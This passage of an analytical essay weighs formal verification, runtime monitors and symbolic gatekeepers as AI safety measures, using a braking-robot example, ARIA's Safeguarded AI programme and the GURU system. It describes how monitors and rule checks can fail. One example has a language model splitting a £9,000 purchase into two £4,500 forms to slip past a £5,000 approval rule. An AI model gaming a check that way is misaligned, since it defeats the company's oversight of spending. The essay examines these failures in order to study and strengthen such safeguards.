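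Biology is harder still, because deciding from first principles whether a new virus would harm people means predicting what it does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest known living cells, which was close to the limit of what was then possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complicated. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

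A designer can avoid the simulation by restricting the synthesiser to a list of sequences known to be harmless. Proving that it never makes anything else is fairly easy. But most researchers who order DNA want new sequences, so the machine would be of little use to them.

The other major difficulty is modelling people. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone gives it the wrong caption, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where a user will post an answer. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as "harm" in borderline cases. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable, since such a model would itself be an AGI.

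*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof of this kind is feasible and warns that it might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro has replied that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. He seems to be right, but this settles little, because a hazard such as a wet floor is consistent with known physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even with a perfect physical theory, the verifier would still need facts about the particular cells or floors involved.

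A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that a particular machine matches that design. A buyer can use a laptop to check a proof about the design of a DNA synthesiser, but needs inspection and trust to establish that the machine on the bench has no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot make any such inspection.

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would do much of the work, though they admitted that turning everything a network knows into explicit code might itself require AGI, which could be too late. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. The Lean proofs of 2026 suggest that this was about right. But those proofs advanced the verifier much more than the world model, because mathematical theorems don't depend on measurements of the physical world.

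### Ranges, odds and monitors

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the general objection that the world is too complicated to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least exposes them to criticism.

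The third answer is the strongest, because an engineer can see a = 2 in the robot's model and ask whether it holds on wet floors. The second answer is weaker than it looks, because the AI's predictions may exist only in its weights, where no verifier can use them. A guarantee is also harder to achieve than an attack, since it has to cover every possible plan and an attacker needs only one that works.

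Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for people without predicting what they will do, by listing a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for every one. A wider set makes the model safer but the system less useful. Suppose that the robot must stop before it touches anyone, and that on a dry floor it stops in 1.5 seconds and 2 metres. A person who may walk towards it at up to 1.5 m/s covers 2.25 metres in that time, so the robot has to react when they are 4.25 metres apart. If the model also allows for a sprinter at 8 m/s, the distance rises to 14 metres, and the robot would hardly move in a busy corridor.

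Probabilities can soften this trade-off. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved of the model should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the robot makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 96.5 per cent for an hour (36,000 steps) and 75 per cent for an eight-hour shift (288,000 steps). To promise 99.9 per cent for a shift, the engineer needs an ε of about 3.5 in a billion. That figure is still an empirical claim. Supporting it by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 2.7 years of continuous driving without an error, even if errors occurred independently. The result would also apply only to floors like those in the test.

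Engineers can also check the assumptions while the system runs. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a sophisticated but unproved controller stays in charge as long as the system is well inside its safe limits. Near the edge, a monitor hands control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. For the robot, the monitor can compute the room to spare, where d is the distance to the obstacle:

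d − vt − v²/(2a).

The backup brakes as soon as this quantity reaches zero. During the reaction time, the robot travels exactly vt. After that, d and the remaining braking distance v²/(2a) both shrink at rate v, so the robot stops just as it reaches the obstacle. The proof does not depend on the main controller, which could be a neural network of any size. A short formula like this, which makes a safety proof easy to check, is a simple kind of certificate. For more complicated systems, researchers train networks to find certificates and use a separate program to check them.

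The monitor still relies on the assumed deceleration, a. On the wet floor, the braking distance it computes shrinks only half as fast as the real gap, and the robot hits the obstacle. The robot therefore also needs to check the floor. At 2 m/s, the guarantee that it stops within 2.5 metres holds for any deceleration above about 1.33 m/s², which the robot can measure whenever it slows for a corner. Measuring it for the first time during an emergency stop is too late, so the robot should keep to 1.79 m/s until it has tested the floor. Even then, there may be a puddle beyond the part it tested.

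*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would do this more generally. They would learn a predictive model and a symbolic summary of it, run proofs on the summary, and correct both when events don't match them. The paper cites earlier measurements of the error such a summary introduces, but it presents the complete design as a vision.

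### What Safeguarded AI has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme David Dalrymple designed. It began in 2024 and aimed to use frontier AI, with mathematical guarantees, for jobs such as balancing energy grids. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

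The plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from June 2026, the agency also dropped a planned second round of work on physical applications and made Nora Ammann the programme's director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027.

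ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has so far produced mainly theory and preparatory work. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, at least seven of which had closed by September 2026. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. On a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build verified security software in eight-week cycles, with a partner organisation attacking each result. ARIA has not reported an AI system that operates physical equipment under the kind of guarantee the original thesis described.

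Cybersecurity suits formal verification because a program is already a symbolic object and needs no model of the physical world. In an earlier American programme, verified components including the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Earlier studies of verified software found that the unverified code around such components still needs testing. ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics, but its programme has moved towards the kind of problem that the critics thought formal methods could handle.

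Ammann still wants to reach power systems and medical devices later, using a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The revised thesis also treats one of the critics' points as an open problem: how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in front of them.

### Where designers now put the symbols

In all these schemes, the symbols constrain a learned system but don't do its reasoning. Sun (2026) generalizes this in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that every computational model simplifies reality and that explicit reasoning makes up for some of what the model leaves out. On this view, a machine with a richer model needs less explicit reasoning.

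Sun uses the example of a traffic light. Drivers cannot work out the path of every vehicle at a junction, so the light reduces the problem to three colours. Autonomous vehicles that share their positions and plans could cross without it, but pedestrians would still need a signal because they cannot inspect the vehicles' internal models. Symbols would then have moved from the mechanism of intelligence to its interface with people, in the form of specifications, explanations and laws.

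The essay presents an argument without experiments. Its argument fits the history of translation, in which learned models made hand-written grammars unnecessary for most users, but it fits Stockfish less well, since Stockfish still relies heavily on explicit search. A pedestrian signal protects people only if vehicles obey it, and likewise an interface that only describes what an AI is supposed to do provides no guarantee.

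Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, connect learned components through interfaces that they call symbolic seams. At each seam, one component must pass the next an object of a declared type. The seam checks the object against a numbered version of the rules and records the result. For example, in an office assistant that handles purchases, a language model reads an employee's email and fills in a form with an amount and an approver. The seam rejects any form for more than £5,000 that lacks a second approver. If the company lowers the limit, an engineer changes the rule and retests that seam without retraining the model.

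Schuler and colleagues illustrate their design with an office assistant of this general kind but do not report a test. They claim only that a seam makes the declared interface checkable. If the model split a £9,000 order into two forms for £4,500 each, both would pass, because the rule cannot express that the two forms belong together.

Symbolic components have the most control in GURU, a system from the American company MSBAI for engineering and space operations. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) divide authority among three parts: learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each important action against hard limits, and a trusted physics program makes the final decision. They reject using a learned model's own confidence to decide, because it shares the model's blind spots.

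In one test, GURU set up simulations of airflow around aircraft shapes it had not seen before. The share of simulations that converged, or settled on an answer, rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent over 100 attempts. In another test, a learned model working under a trusted orbital calculation scored highest of five methods at estimating the risk of collisions in orbit, ahead of fine-tuned language models. GURU also coordinated up to 200 aircraft, but only in simulation, and its use in controlling a nuclear reactor is still only planned.

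These are the developer's own results. Most measure usefulness, and none show how often the rules engine stopped a dangerous action or let one through. GURU's final authority is itself a model. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be the braking formula, and somebody would still have to notice the water.

### Would developers use it?

A working design would protect people only if developers chose to use it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but objects to offering it as a substitute for generally capable AI, partly because it would be uncompetitive. For example, a company whose robots slow down for possible puddles and stop for possible sprinters will deliver fewer parcels than a rival that accepts a little more risk.

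Grosvenor and colleagues say that their design loses no accuracy, but they base this on orbital collision risk, for which physicists have excellent equations. A general-purpose assistant that drafts letters, gives medical advice and writes code has no comparable equations to consult.

Regulation could remove the disadvantage by imposing the same costs on everyone, as it does for aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to have to show that those systems are safe, and Tegmark and Omohundro's certified chips would need worldwide standards. But Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and ARIA says events have refuted its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

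Companies can adopt verified security software without such an agreement. Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems depend on. A water company can install one whatever its competitors do. The proof also does not depend on who wrote the attacking program.
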